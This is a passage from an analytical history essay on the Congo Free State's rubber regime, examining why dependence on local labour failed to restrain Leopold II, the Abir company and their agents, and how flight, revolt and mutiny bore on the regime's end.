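Prisoners died every day at Abir's posts in 1899, and others starved in the Anversoise concession. The companies had a reason to keep hostages alive, since a man whose wife had died in the hostage house had nothing to go back for. But hostages were as replaceable as collectors, because a post could seize other women. A death might even frighten the next village into delivering sooner. The need for living hostages protected them only if somebody at the post thought that feeding them was easier than finding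 more.

### Whether paid trade would have earned more

Someone who believes that dependence restrains rulers can reply that the companies were bad at business and might have earned more over time by paying for rubber. In that case, the Congo shows how foolish rulers behave rather than self-interested ones.

There is good evidence that people would have sold rubber voluntarily. Villagers around the Kasai had supplied it to African caravans on credit before the Free State reached them, and merchants in Guinea, in French West Africa, obtained wild rubber through trade. Roes reports that a short boom in private trading followed when Belgium freed the Congo's rubber trade in 1910, though historians have yet to study it. Force also damaged the companies' source of income. Harms argues that Abir's system, which aimed to constantly increase production, exhausted the rubber and had broken down by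 1906.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky make a theoretical argument for the same view. In their model, coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker, because it is an inefficient way of taking from the worker to give to the employer. It can even drive people to work so hard that the extra output is worth less than the suffering it causes them. But the employer prefers a large share of a smaller total if it leaves him with more.

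Forced collection was profitable while it lasted. Lowes and Montero attribute the concession companies' exorbitant profits to it, and by 1900 the state's earlier deficits had become large surpluses. Trade would not necessarily have saved the rubber vines. Harms finds that depletion shaped the rubber boom in free-trade areas as well as in concessions, although for different reasons. When several traders compete for the same wild vines, none gains by sparing a vine that another's suppliers will cut.

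Paid trade could have been more profitable than force for an owner who was willing to wait, but only if the vines lasted and collectors accepted a fairly low price. Abir kept almost 47 of the 49 francs that the three men's rubber was worth. As a rough estimate, if freight, duty and salaries took 10 francs, about 37 were left. If the company had paid the men half the value of the rubber, it would have kept 14.50 francs. At the same yearly output, it would have needed more than 35 years of paid trade to earn what it made in 14 years of forced collection, and its contract was for 30 years. If the men had accepted a quarter of the value, it would have needed only about 19 years. Savings on guards would shorten both periods. The prices that competing traders paid in the Kasai before 1902 are probably the best guide to what collectors would have accepted, although those traders were not always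 peaceful either.

The state had even less reason to prefer trade. Harms gives the export duty on Abir's rubber as half a franc a kilogram. The state kept nearly all of the 7 francs, before costs, when its own officials collected rubber by force. To earn as much from the duty alone, it would have needed private traders to export about 13 kilograms for every kilogram its officials collected. It could have raised the duty, as Olson's stationary bandit would, but traders would then have offered villagers less, and free villagers could have refused to collect rubber.

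## Why future income did not restrain the king, the companies or their agents

In 1892 the Free State gave Abir the right to collect rubber until 1922 and the Anversoise until 1942, so short leases cannot explain why the companies ruined their territories. Abir would also bear any loss itself. Its contract, which Lowes and Montero translate, let it exploit the forest "at the sole risk and peril of the concessionary". Yet both companies gave up control in 1906, when hardly any rubber was left.

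According to the argument from dependence, a ruler spares the people he needs if he is patient and secure enough to care about future losses and controls those who act for him. The king and the companies' owners took some steps to protect their future income. But the men who ran the posts expected to leave within two or three years, and the owners paid them for the rubber they sent in the meantime.

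### Abir's boom and collapse

Abir's output grew for most of the company's life. Its results survive only for some years:

| Year | Rubber | Posts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892–94 | – | – | 131,340 francs over two years |
| 1895 | 70 tonnes | – | – |
| 1898 | 410 tonnes | 11 | 2,482,697 francs |
| 1900 | About 770 tonnes at most | – | The highest in its history |
| 1903 | 951 tonnes | 49 | The second highest |
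| 1904 | About half the 1903 figure | – | Falling |
| 1906 | – | – | The state takes over in September |

In 1897 each kilogram of rubber cost Abir 1.35 francs. The collector received 25 centimes of this, and the rest went on transport, storage and export duty. Rubber sold for about 6.40 francs a kilogram in 1894 and between 8 and 10 francs in 1898. For 1898 Abir paid a dividend of 1,100 francs on each share with a face value of 500 francs.

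The 1900 figure for rubber is inferred from the state's receipts. Harms calculated that dividends, a 2 per cent tax on Abir's profits and the export duty together brought the state nearly 2.57 million francs, about a tenth of its budget. The state's 1,000 shares earned 2,100 francs each, or 2.1 million. Abir paid 4.2 million francs in dividends altogether, so the profits tax must have come to at least 84,000 francs. That leaves at most 384,000 francs of export duty, equivalent to about 770 tonnes of rubber at half a franc a kilogram.

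Abir's average post sent in 37 tonnes of rubber in 1898 and only 19 tonnes in 1903, though the company's total output had not yet fallen. Output per post fell partly because new posts took over villages from old ones, but the drop also suggests that Abir kept up production by moving into forest it had not yet stripped. According to Harms, the exhausted areas around the posts eventually merged, after which the company lost control and production plummeted. Production figures suggest that other concession companies followed the same pattern. La Lulanga, Abir's neighbour downstream, collected only 7 tonnes in 1905.

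### Whether the owners expected a short future

Leopold's need for money explains why the state began to take rubber by force, but not why it continued once the state had surpluses, as it did by 1900. Even then, Roes writes, Leopold kept the administration short of funds so that he could spend on imperial projects and his own glory. Macalpine cites Félicien Cattier, a professor at Brussels, who estimated that the crown domain alone had earned at least 70 million francs in ten years, nearly three times what Belgium had lent the state in 1890. Cattier traced more than 18 million francs to property purchases in just two Belgian districts, and estimated that the palace at Laeken would eventually cost 30 million.

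*The Founding of the Congo Independent State* repeats an estimate that Leopold took at least $20 million (about 100 million francs) out of the country. Roes cites the historian Jean-Philippe Peemans, who warns that such transfers were unusual for a colony but fairly modest, and that many accounts exaggerate their importance.

Leopold's buildings suggest that he cared a good deal about the distant future, at least in Belgium. Once he had spent rubber income on a palace or an estate, the destruction of the vines could not harm it. A patient ruler who can invest his income elsewhere has reason to preserve its source only if the source would earn more than the other investment. This weakens the argument that dependence on local labour restrains rulers, because that argument assumes a patient ruler will protect the source of his income.

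Leopold also had reason to doubt that he would keep the Congo, and such a risk makes future income worth less to a ruler. The loan agreement of 1890 gave Belgium the right to annex the Congo ten years later, France had the right of first refusal, and Leopold was already 57 when Abir received its concession. But he granted leases that would outlast him and spent heavily for fifteen years on expeditions to the Nile, which suggests that he did not expect to leave soon. Rubber income helped the state to conquer and hold the country, and even a patient ruler may accept the ruin of one district if its rubber pays for lasting control of others.

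The owners might have hurried because they expected the price of rubber to fall. *Rubber in Brazil* (1977) reports that Asian plantation rubber reached world markets in the years after 1906, and that wild rubber from the Amazon could not match it in price or quality. Lowes and Montero place the large fall in prices after 1910. Anyone who foresaw this would have been right to sell early, because rubber left in the vines until 1920 would have been worth little.

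There is little sign that anyone in the Free State foresaw a time when rubber would no longer be worth collecting. In 1896 the state ordered Abir to plant 150 rubber trees or vines for every tonne it exported, and in 1902 raised the number to 500. It later insisted on a species that gave no rubber for its first eight years, which made sense only if the state expected rubber to be worth collecting well after 1910. Investors seem to have been just as confident. After Abir reorganised in 1898, its shares were worth 14,300 francs each, nearly seven years of dividends at the record level of 1900.

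The price was still rising when the vines ran out. Rubber sold for 13.50 francs a kilogram at Antwerp at about the time Abir gave up its concession. A kilogram left in the forest in 1898 would therefore have risen in value by 4 to 7 per cent a year, and a living vine would have kept producing more. Haste cost the owners money, but the agreement of September 1906 reduced their loss. The state agreed to pay Abir 4.50 francs for each kilogram the state collected in the concession until 1952, thirty years after the original lease would have ended.

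### When vines became scarcer than people

In its first years, Abir had more rubber vines than it could use, and its output was limited by how many villages it could force to work. But the vines grew thinly, at an average of about one to the acre. Within 18 months of the opening of the post at Basankusu, collectors had used up all the vines within 10 kilometres. At the average density, that area of about 314 square kilometres would have contained some 78,000 vines.

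The vines disappeared so fast because of how people harvested them. A collector could tap a vine and wait, sometimes all day, for the latex to run into a pot. It was quicker to chop the vine into lengths and squeeze them out on the ground, but this killed it. Abir banned cutting the vines in 1892 and again in 1904, to little effect. Some villagers also destroyed vines on purpose, hoping the company would leave once the rubber was gone.

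By 1903 there was little fresh forest to move into. The concession covered about 80,000 square kilometres and had 49 posts. If the posts had been evenly spaced, each would have had an area with a radius of only 23 kilometres. By 1904 vines were running out as far as 50 miles (80 kilometres) from the posts, and villages fought each other over those that remained.

Abir still had plenty of collectors, with 47,000 listed in its books in 1906. At the usual quota of about 104 kilograms a year each, that many men would have owed nearly 4,900 tonnes a year, but even in 1903 the company exported less than a fifth of this. Some of the listed men may have died or fled, and most of the others must have been delivering far less than their quota. After the state took over, it cut the quota to 6 kilograms a year, and some men struggled to find even that.

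This changed how much a worker's life was worth to those who depended on him. At 8 francs a kilogram, a man who delivered his full quota in 1898 brought in rubber worth about 830 francs a year. A man who delivered 6 kilograms at the higher price of 1906 brought in only about 80 francs' worth. His death cost the collecting authority even less, because someone else could probably find the same rubber. Rulers who depend on local workers to collect a resource may stop needing them when it runs out.

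Some officials were already putting the rubber vines ahead of the people who gathered the rubber. Roes quotes a letter from Jules Jacques, the state's commissioner for the district of Lake Leopold II, about people from Inongo who had cut down vines. Jacques told a subordinate that the state must beat them into "absolute submission or complete extinction", and instructed him to warn them that Jacques would kill them all if they cut another vine. The warning may have been a bluff.

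Abir had a much narrower interest in its villagers than Olson's stationary bandit, who takes a share of everything his subjects produce. Its contract gave it rubber, gum copal and other forest products. It earned nothing from a good cassava harvest, and it gained from children's survival only if they grew up in time to collect rubber before it ran out. The state had more reason to protect the villagers, because it would still need taxpayers and workers after the rubber was gone. But it also held half of Abir's shares, and Macalpine saw this financial interest as the greatest obstacle to reform.

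### What an agent gained by waiting

The owners did try to protect their future income by ordering rubber to be planted. By 1904 each Abir post was using about a hundred workers on its plantation, and the one at Bongandanga supposedly held more than a million plants. But the state's forestry officers found that many plantations were smaller than the rules required and some existed only on paper. Abir also planted vines that looked like *Landolphia* but gave no rubber. There is no evidence that any of these plantations ever produced rubber.

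An agent had no reason to look after the rubber vines. He usually stayed at a post for about two years, so only his successors would have collected the rubber from vines he preserved. His salary was 1,800 francs a year, sometimes rising to 2,100, but he also received a 2 per cent commission on the rubber his post produced. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga earned 16,800 francs in commission, eight times the higher salary. The company hired agents on the understanding that they would raise their post's output by half a tonne to three tonnes a month, and it deducted the lost profit from their pay if output fell short.

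Suppose a collector can get 1 kilogram of rubber a year from a vine by tapping it carefully, or 3 kilograms at once by cutting it up. Over ten years, careful tapping would give the company 10 kilograms instead of 3. But an agent who is leaving in two years would receive commission on only 2 kilograms if the vine were tapped, and on 3 if it were cut up. At 8 francs a kilogram and a 2 per cent commission, he would earn 32 centimes from tapping and 48 from cutting. He could get vines cut up without ordering it, by setting a quota that villagers could not meet in any other way.

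Longer service would not have solved the whole problem, because an agent who spared his vines could still lose them to collectors from another village or post. By ending competition between companies, the concession might have protected the forest, but Abir recreated competition among its employees by paying each for his own output.

Economists often recommend commission as a remedy for the principal-agent problem because it gives an employee a stake in what his employer wants. Abir's commission very successfully gave its agents a stake in rubber, but none in the vines or the people that next year's rubber would come from.

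Abir could have tried to reward agents for preserving both the vines and the people. Vines were hard to count, and the plantations that existed only on paper suggest that agents would have cheated. People were easier to count, since every post already kept a list of the men in the surrounding villages for setting quotas. Abir could have reduced an agent's commission when the number of men fell. Agents might have falsified these figures too, but the lists gave Abir at least a rough measure of its workforce, and it chose to use them only to calculate how much rubber each village owed.

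### Short service and weak supervision

The further down the organisation a man stood, the less the future of the concession mattered to him:

| | Time in the concession | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Abir | Until 1922, by contract | The profit on all the rubber |
| European agent | About two years at a post | A salary of about 2,000 francs, plus commission |
| Sentry | Often one year | Goods worth about 36 francs a year, plus whatever he took from villagers |

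For a sentry, plunder was worth far more than his wages. A man who planned to leave after a year with several women to sell would not benefit if a village was still prosperous in ten years. He was much like Olson's roving bandit, although the company he served had a thirty-year lease. The company could punish him for a shortfall in rubber, but the villagers bore the loss of everything else he took.

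Many Europeans could not count on completing their service, and the risk of dying of fever gave them another reason to take their commissions while they could. Roes lists high mortality, poor working conditions, modest pay and low prestige among the reasons the state struggled to recruit. The state lowered its standards, kept men who had disgraced themselves, and left many posts to young, inexperienced and untrained recruits.

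Observers at the time often blamed the quality of these recruits. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State* quotes the British vice-consul Michell, who in 1906 described the agents as "able, willing, and intelligent men" but thought there were too few of them and they had too much to do. One man might have to build houses and roads, collect rubber, find food, run the police and act as a judge. The historian Jean Stengers likewise saw the perpetrators as ordinary Belgians caught in a violent system. If he and Michell were right, better men in the same posts would have faced the same incentives.

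Supervision was minimal. In 1903 Abir had 58 agents, or one for about every 1,400 square kilometres. The only state employee in the concession was the police commander who punished villages for short deliveries, and Abir paid him a bonus for doing it well. The state's own posts were often just as isolated. Roes describes officials who ran short of trade goods and had to find food, labour and revenue however they could, so the men at many posts lived by raiding the surrounding area.

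### What the companies and Brussels knew

The owners could not watch what their men did in the forest, but they had information about it. Abir's posts recorded the deaths of prisoners and the imprisonment of chiefs. In 1900 the governor-general complained of the companies' abuses, and in 1901 several Belgian newspapers published a former Abir agent's report on the company's abuses.

According to Roes, Baron Nisco noted in December 1903 that the violence Europeans routinely used against Africans had no legal basis. Nisco, who was acting president of the appeal court at Boma and later a member of the commission of inquiry, thought the state had to tolerate this violence because the law gave Europeans too few means of making unwilling people work. The state's senior judges thus knew that its officials were breaking the law and that its revenue depended on their doing so.

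The government in Brussels responded in November 1903 by limiting forced labour to 40 hours a month, but a complicated system for converting hours into rubber and other goods left officials room to demand more. The government had also made clear that the new rules were meant to put existing practice in order rather than reform it. Revenue was therefore supposed to keep rising, according to Roes, who cites a letter of 27 January 1904 to the governor-general from Hubert Droogmans, a senior official in Brussels. If an hour's work produced about the same amount of rubber as before, a real limit on hours would have reduced the yield from men who worked far longer than 40 hours a month. Officials could hardly enforce the limit and also raise revenue, and their careers depended on the revenue.

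According to Roes, Leopold himself pushed his subordinates relentlessly to increase production, and officials' promotion, pay and even supplies could depend on how much they raised. It is harder to establish what he knew about particular killings. A large part of the state's archives was burned when Belgium annexed the Congo, though Roes thinks the aim was probably to hide the king's finances.

Two months after the commission of inquiry left Abir's concession, a royal high commissioner arrived to check that the company was carrying out reforms and learned that it did not intend to make any. He appointed two deputy prosecutors. One investigated only missionaries, and the other brought few cases against Abir's men.

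The owners had little control over their agents' methods but a great deal over their terms of employment, which they used to demand more rubber. Agents lost pay when output fell but were usually not penalised when villagers died. Roes adds that in some cases district commissioners or even the vice governor-general ordered extreme violence. This evidence weakens the defence that the owners had simply lost control of their agents. Some of the violence served the agents at the owners' expense, especially where it helped to strip the vines, but much of it produced the rising revenue the owners had asked for.

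### Beyond the king's greed

The best-known explanation of the atrocities is Leopold's greed. Roes traces this account to two traditions. After 1908, Belgian officials and colonial lobbyists celebrated Leopold as the generous and far-sighted founder of their colony. When the state's archives opened in the 1980s, Daniel Vangroenweghe and Jules Marchal used them to portray him as a villain, but they still focused on him. English-speaking historians rediscovered the subject in the 1960s through the reform campaign's writings, which had also concentrated on Leopold and his legal system.

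Edmund Morel, the campaign's leading writer, argued in *King Leopold's Rule in Africa* (1904) that trade depends on recognising that Africans own their land and its produce, so that Europeans have to buy what they want. Once a state claims the produce as its own, he reasoned, it no longer has to buy it, and only force will make people gather it. For Morel this was "the fundamental cause" of every abuse in the Congo, and the only remedy was to restore trade. His theory is valuable because it explains why the violence became a system rather than a series of crimes by bad officials.

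Roes accepts that forced labour always relies on violence, but he does not think the legal system can explain how extreme that violence became. Cotton growing under later Belgian rule was just as compulsory for Congolese farmers, but it did not produce the same culture of violence. Morel's theory also explains little of the violence outside the rubber districts.

Roes therefore proposes seven causes that reinforced each other: the conquest of the country and the ideology that justified it, the pursuit of revenue, a state too poor to supervise or supply its men, the state's violent response to African resistance, its dealings with existing African powers, the perpetrators' personal motives, and racism.

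The state's dealings with African powers raise a problem for any theory that assumes rulers choose the most profitable method. Before 1892, raiders from the east took hostages in the Lopori basin and ransomed them for ivory. The Free State, which intended to stay, drove them out and then used much the same tactics to collect its taxes. Roes thinks that Zanzibaris and other intermediaries passed on these methods, which officials then adapted. The raiders did not intend to stay. They came for ivory and slaves, which were valuable enough to carry over long distances, and did not need a steady supply of labour from the villages they attacked. The state had steamers and wanted bulky rubber every fortnight, so its demands never stopped. Villagers apparently preferred the raiders.

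Roes does not estimate how much each cause contributed, and describes his list as a starting point for research on particular places and times. His example of cotton in the Belgian colony suggests that weak supervision and impunity did much to make the earlier violence so extreme. The colony was still racist and still forced people to work, but it had more control over its officials, and the worst physical abuse gradually declined. The comparison is imperfect because cotton grows in fields, where an official can see whether people are working.

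### Racism, fear and cruelty

Some of the violence is hard to explain by profit. The sentries who killed Nsala's wife and daughter opened fire three days before the rubber was due. Roes objects to treating the perpetrators as "profit-maximizing stick-figures" who became more brutal only when it was profitable. Many used their unchecked power for sexual or psychological satisfaction, and each unpunished act made the next one easier. Jan Vansina suggested that loneliness and illness played a part. The anthropologist Johannes Fabian found that Europeans in Central Africa were often feverish, drunk or drugged. They were also few, and fear could make them strike first.

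Racism made all this easier. Roes describes letters and memoirs in which Europeans expressed hatred and contempt for the people around them and wrote of them as beasts of burden. Courts gave light sentences for crimes against Africans, which confirmed that their lives counted for little. The historian Jean-Luc Vellut notes that Muslim auxiliaries from the east also despised the non-Muslim villagers, and that this too made brutality easier.

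Nobody has measured how much of the violence had no economic purpose, and the evidence is hardly good enough to do so. A flogging could both satisfy an agent's cruelty and frighten his collectors. Most of the violence that Casement described followed a demand for rubber or food, so the pursuit of revenue probably explains better than cruelty does where and when people suffered. But the rubber system also created opportunities for violence that brought in no revenue, because it put armed men in the villages and left them unsupervised.

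The argument from dependence is supposed to hold even for a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects, so contempt alone does not weaken it. Hatred does, because someone who enjoys hurting people, or wants them to fear him, may go on hurting them even when it costs him money. Racism could also mislead a ruler who wanted only income, by giving him false beliefs about how people would respond to pay and punishment.

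### The belief that Africans would not work

Europeans commonly used the idea of the "lazy native" to explain why villagers were reluctant to work for them, and officials used it to present forced labour as education. Macalpine reports that even the commissioners of inquiry, who criticised much else, thought Africans naturally lazy and believed compulsion would do them good. He answered that many Congolese peoples were keen traders and that people everywhere would work if employers treated them kindly and paid them properly. Macalpine was a senior figure in a missionary society and wanted the system abolished, but the rubber trade that existed before the Free State supports his view.

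The state's own actions also cast doubt on the belief that villagers were too lazy to work for pay. In 1892 it forbade villagers to sell rubber and traders to buy it, which would have been pointless if villagers had been unwilling to gather rubber to sell. At least some of the men who drew up the decrees must have known that villagers would sell it, and for them the claim of laziness was a convenient excuse for paying less.

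Others were probably sincere, since the commissioners had no need to please the companies. Daily experience could seem to prove them right, because few people would choose to spend ten days in a flooded or dangerous forest for a handful of beads. But an agent who had never offered a decent price could not find out what one would achieve, so he would underestimate what he could earn by paying people, however carefully he planned for the future.

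The belief that Africans were lazy did the most damage when the vines began to run out. An agent who held it would blame a shortfall in rubber on the men rather than the forest. His harsher punishments would then destroy his workforce and drive the men to cut up the remaining vines to satisfy him.

Leopold and the company's managers made a similar mistake, or pretended to. As output collapsed, Abir would not admit that its stocks of rubber were falling and publicly blamed missionaries for stirring up revolt. When the state took over the concession in September 1906, Leopold told the shareholders that exports would return to normal within two years. The state sent 650 soldiers under 12 European officers to make people work again. They came back four months later and reported that almost no rubber plants were left.

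## Flight, refusal and revolt, and what ended the rubber regime

The 650 soldiers who came to Abir's old concession in 1906 could force men into the forest but could not get rubber where none was left. For more than ten years before that, the state had depended on villagers to collect the rubber it badly wanted. According to the argument from dependence, people in this position can protect themselves by leaving or refusing to work. Congolese villagers tried both, and also destroyed vines, killed agents and fought the army. Their resistance made rubber much more expensive for the state to collect but seldom won them better terms, because the state could usually do more harm to a village than the village could do to it.

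### Flight

The country had a lot of empty land, so people had somewhere to flee. Roes notes that those who did not want to produce for Europeans could often live off their own farms or move away. Some left for good, and others hid until the soldiers had gone. But those who fled lost their crops, and a man whose wife was in the hostage house had to leave her behind. A family that fled but stayed within the Free State also risked settling near another post with its own quotas.

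Crossing a border did not necessarily help either, because Leopold's concession system spread to the neighbouring French colony. Borders were more useful for obtaining weapons. The Chokwe, who lived along the frontier with Portuguese Angola, obtained modern guns and ammunition through traders there and fought the state's expeditions for about ten years. *Les soldats de Bula Matari* (2022), a history of the colonial army, discusses their war ("Bula Matari" was a Congolese name for the state).

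Officials eventually tried to stop people fleeing by restricting their movement. Van Oost and Henriet, in *After Red Rubber*, describe how the state divided the country into chieftaincies in 1906. From 1910 every Congolese person had to belong to one and needed a European official's permission to leave it. Aruwimi, a northern district, had 55 recognised chiefs in 1908 and 293 chiefs and sub-chiefs in 1912. Soldiers also moved remote villages to sites near roads. In Domar's account, the Russian state had restricted its peasants' movement in much the same way.

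### Destroying the vines

Villagers who cut down vines withheld rubber permanently. This was dangerous because a village without vines still owed its quota, and officials punished the cutting itself. After people from Inongo cut vines at Ibali, District Commissioner Jacques threatened in a letter to "exterminate them to the last man" if they did it again.

Jacques's threat was easier to believe because he did not depend on Inongo alone for rubber. Inongo was one settlement in a large district, and its destruction might have persuaded all the others not to destroy their vines. Roes cites the letter as an extreme example of a common reaction. Many officials saw no effective answer to resistance except more violence.

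Before the Free State arrived, villagers around the Kasai could leave rubber in the forest until a trader paid for it. Under the rubber tax, they could still leave it there, but doing so was an offence for which they could be punished.

### Open revolt

The Budja, who lived between the Mongala and Congo rivers, were among the state's most persistent opponents. In 1891, before the rubber regime began, they ambushed a Belgian non-commissioned officer and killed him and 73 of his 75 soldiers. In November 1898 they killed a lieutenant and a company agent, and then the first detachment that came to help. The state sent 250 soldiers to punish them. According to *Les soldats de Bula Matari*, nearly 900 villagers, including women and children, died in the fighting with the Budja. Soldiers burned abandoned villages and, when the fighting grew harder, killed their prisoners.

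The state arrested the main Budja chiefs in 1901, but the Budja rose again in 1905. This time a commissioner named Gérard negotiated with them and restored the state's authority without using troops. Years of resistance may have made officials more willing to negotiate.

Most villages were much weaker militarily. According to research quoted by Roes, Abir had little difficulty containing resistance in its concession for its first ten years. If a revolt grew too big for the company's own men, steamers could bring state troops from Basankusu within days.

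Villages would have been safer if they had all refused at once. Suppose the soldiers can attack five villages a month. If five villages refuse to collect rubber, the soldiers can attack them all. If a hundred refuse, each has only a one in twenty chance of being attacked that month. But the first villages to refuse take by far the greatest risk, and they cannot be sure that others will follow. So although the company needed rubber from the whole concession, its soldiers could deal with villages one at a time.

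A few African rulers were strong enough to bargain with the state. Roes writes that they could soften its demands, often by passing the burden on to weaker neighbours. Their position was still insecure. The state gave Djabir, a sultan in the Uele region, a rank equivalent to captain in its army, and he was a loyal ally for years. When he began to act independently, the state sent 450 soldiers against him. His men mortally wounded their commander, so the state sent 600 more, drove Djabir out and divided his land among three of his vassals.

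### The soldiers' mutinies

Leopold also depended on his African soldiers, who outnumbered their European officers by about 45 to one. They had far more leverage than the rubber collectors because they carried rifles, lived together and knew how the army fought. They mutinied on a large scale three times.

The first mutiny began at Luluabourg, in the Kasai, on 4 July 1895. Soldiers opened fire on their officers at the morning roll call, then caught and killed the commander, Captain Pelzer. *Les soldats de Bula Matari* lists several grievances, including late pay and Pelzer's brutal discipline. Many of the men had served under Ngongo Leteta, a chief whom the state executed in 1893. Others had joined the army expecting to grow rich on slaves and ivory, as they had in the eastern wars, but found that the state kept the ivory. The mutineers got ammunition from Portuguese territory, and the state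 took twelve years to defeat the last of them.

In February 1897 a second mutiny wrecked the largest of Leopold's expeditions to the Nile. Baron Dhanis was leading about 3,000 soldiers, who called him *Fimbo Mingi*, or "many lashes". Smallpox had broken out, and food was short because the column lived by plunder. The soldiers of the advance guard killed most of their officers and scattered with their weapons. Piani Kandolo, one of their leaders, said they had rebelled "because we were treated like slaves". The expedition never crossed the frontier, and the state did not subdue the last group of mutineers until early 1901.

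The third mutiny, in April 1900, took place at Shinkakasa, the fort that guarded the capital, Boma. The state had sent many of the earlier mutineers there as forced labourers. It had made other men re-enlist after they completed their service, although an order of 1894 forbade keeping soldiers beyond their term. The men took the keys to the armoury from a sergeant and fired on the officers' mess and on a passenger steamer in the harbour. About 300 escaped into the bush. The state caught 18 of them trying to slip back into town and had them shot in front of the assembled European residents.

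This mutiny was much shorter and less deadly than the others, but it alarmed the government more because foreign consuls had watched it happen. The government then began to improve soldiers' living conditions and ordered frequent inspections to make sure that European staff treated soldiers as instructed. The new commander of the fort, Major Michel, toured every district to check. He was so strict with Europeans that several officials on leave threatened not to return to the Congo if he went there, but Leopold confirmed his appointment.

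The soldiers therefore won something, because the state could not hold the country without them and had learned how dangerous a mutiny could be. It is unclear how much their pay or food improved, and any improvement came too late for the mutineers, most of whom the state had hunted down, executed or driven abroad. To make another mutiny harder, the government also decided to mix ethnic groups in every unit so that none would predominate, and barred men who had served the eastern slave traders.

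The soldiers did not use their strength to help villagers either. The mutineers at Luluabourg put 150 women labourers in chains before looting the station, and those who fled Shinkakasa raped and killed women on their way through the forest.

Under Belgian rule, officials were still concerned with keeping soldiers loyal. Joseph Dandoy, an official in Aruwimi, forced a girl of about twelve to live with him, and soldiers later accused him of abusing their wives at three posts. The courts acquitted him, but the government removed him in 1914. Van Oost and Henriet conclude that his superiors worried less about the women than about relations between soldiers and officers and unrest in the surrounding villages.

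### Workers and supporters

Leopold could lose an expedition or a province to a mutiny, but no soldier in the Congo could remove him, because he lived in Brussels. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007) argues in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* that a ruler's conduct depends mainly on how many people could remove him. He calls everyone with some say in choosing the leader the "selectorate". The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

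The size of this coalition determines the cheapest way to keep its members loyal. Suppose a ruler has 10 million francs to spend. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each 100,000 francs, but if he needs a million, he can give each only 10 and will please them more by building schools or railways, which also benefit people outside the coalition. A small coalition is also easier to satisfy because each member has a great deal to lose by backing a rival, so the ruler can keep much of the money for himself.

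Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo under different political systems. In Belgium he needed the cooperation of ministers who answered to an elected parliament. During his reign, Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and in 1886 he backed a large public works programme to reduce unemployment. An 1889 law banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to a twelve-hour day. In the Congo he needed only a small group of officials, officers and business partners, and he let them enrich themselves by force. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at the same time.

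In his terms, Congolese villagers belonged to neither group. Leopold needed their labour but not their support, so he lost nothing politically when they hated him. A worker can be essential to a ruler's income and have no influence over whether the ruler stays in power. This distinction is missing from the argument from dependence.

The comparison is weaker than Bueno de Mesquita suggests. By his own figures, Belgium's electorate initially numbered 137,000 in a population of nearly six million, or about 2 per cent, so few of the workers who gained from the labour laws can have had a vote. Their gains may have owed more to Belgian industry's need for workers it could not force back to work with soldiers and hostages. That would support the fifth premise of the argument from dependence. Ministers and parliament also shaped the laws, so the laws are poor evidence of what Leopold himself would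 have chosen.

Belgium and the Congo also differed in much more than their institutions. Belgium was a rich industrial state and Leopold's own country, while the Congo was a distant territory he was still conquering. Bueno de Mesquita argues that racism need not explain the difference in how Leopold ruled them, citing Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the independent Congo in 1965. Mobutu was African, relied on a small coalition, stole on a vast scale and had opponents tortured. His rule shows that a leader can plunder the Congo without racial contempt for its people, but not how much such contempt added to the violence under Leopold. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that racism may have played some part.

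He also writes that Leopold's supporters in the Force Publique became fabulously wealthy. This can hardly be true of its African rank and file, who were more like armed workers than members of the winning coalition, since the state paid them late and fed them badly.

The wider theory has statistical problems too. Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors tested it on data from many countries and reported that the size of the winning coalition mattered even after they allowed for how democratic each country was. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in the method. Democracies usually have large coalitions, so the two measures overlap heavily. The original analysis included only the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict, so it credited coalition size with everything the two measures shared, as if democracy had been left out.

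Clarke and Stone repeated the analysis with democracy properly included. Of 70 results, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 reversed direction. The original work had associated the largest coalitions with 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too large.

Their criticism weakens the comparison between Belgium and the Congo less. It concerns whether coalition size matters separately from democracy, and Belgium had both a larger coalition and more democracy than the Congo. Either difference could explain why Leopold's government had to take more account of Belgians than of Congolese.

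### What ended Leopold's rule

Roger Casement reached a similar view from experience. By early 1901, two years before his journey up the river, he was suggesting to the British Foreign Office that the Congo's only hope under continued rule from Brussels was a governor who answered to a democratic European authority rather than to an aristocrat interested in profit.

The campaign that helped to end the rubber regime began with European traders, who objected to Leopold's monopolies. Former officials, travellers and missionaries then supplied evidence of atrocities. The Aborigines' Protection Society, a British humanitarian group, publicised this evidence, and from 1904 the Congo Reform Association did too. Campaigners showed photographs of mutilated people at lantern lectures. They also argued that Leopold had perverted colonial rule, an argument that made it easier for supporters of empire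 to join them.

Roes argues that Africans helped to defeat Leopold by resisting him, because the violence he needed to suppress them discredited his claim to be civilising the country. Soldiers came to villages that withheld rubber. Many Congolese described this violence to missionaries, judges and the commission of inquiry, and they provided much of the evidence of it. Their testimony reached people in Britain and Belgium who had some power over the king.

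When the commission confirmed many of the accusations in 1905, the Congo became a political issue in Belgium as well. Leopold's government responded in 1906 with decrees that let people pay tax in money, banned companies' African employees from carrying firearms and required official permission for military operations. Roes thinks continued international pressure contributed significantly to Belgium's decision to annex the Congo in 1908.

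Harms challenges the idea that reformers ended the rubber regime. He found that attempts at reform in Abir's concession had been ineffective, and that its system had already broken down by 1906, when serious debate in Europe was only beginning. This is convincing for Abir, but the exhaustion of its rubber vines cannot explain why Leopold lost the whole country. The reform campaign probably did more than the disappearance of the vines to end his rule, but less to end forced rubber collection.

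The timing supports this division. Forced collection ended district by district, whereas it should have stopped everywhere soon after 1908 if political reform had been decisive. Roes writes that in some areas the loss of vines and people, together with desperate resistance, ended it before annexation. In parts of the Kasai and along the Lomami river, it continued afterwards.

Resistance is hard to separate from the depletion of rubber, because men who had to walk further for less rubber had more reason to rebel. The state also had less reason to suppress them, since an expedition cost about as much in a forest stripped of rubber as in a full one but brought in far less. Villagers were therefore most likely to escape the rubber tax when nobody needed them to collect rubber, which is the opposite of what the argument from dependence predicts.

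### Rubber and violence after 1908

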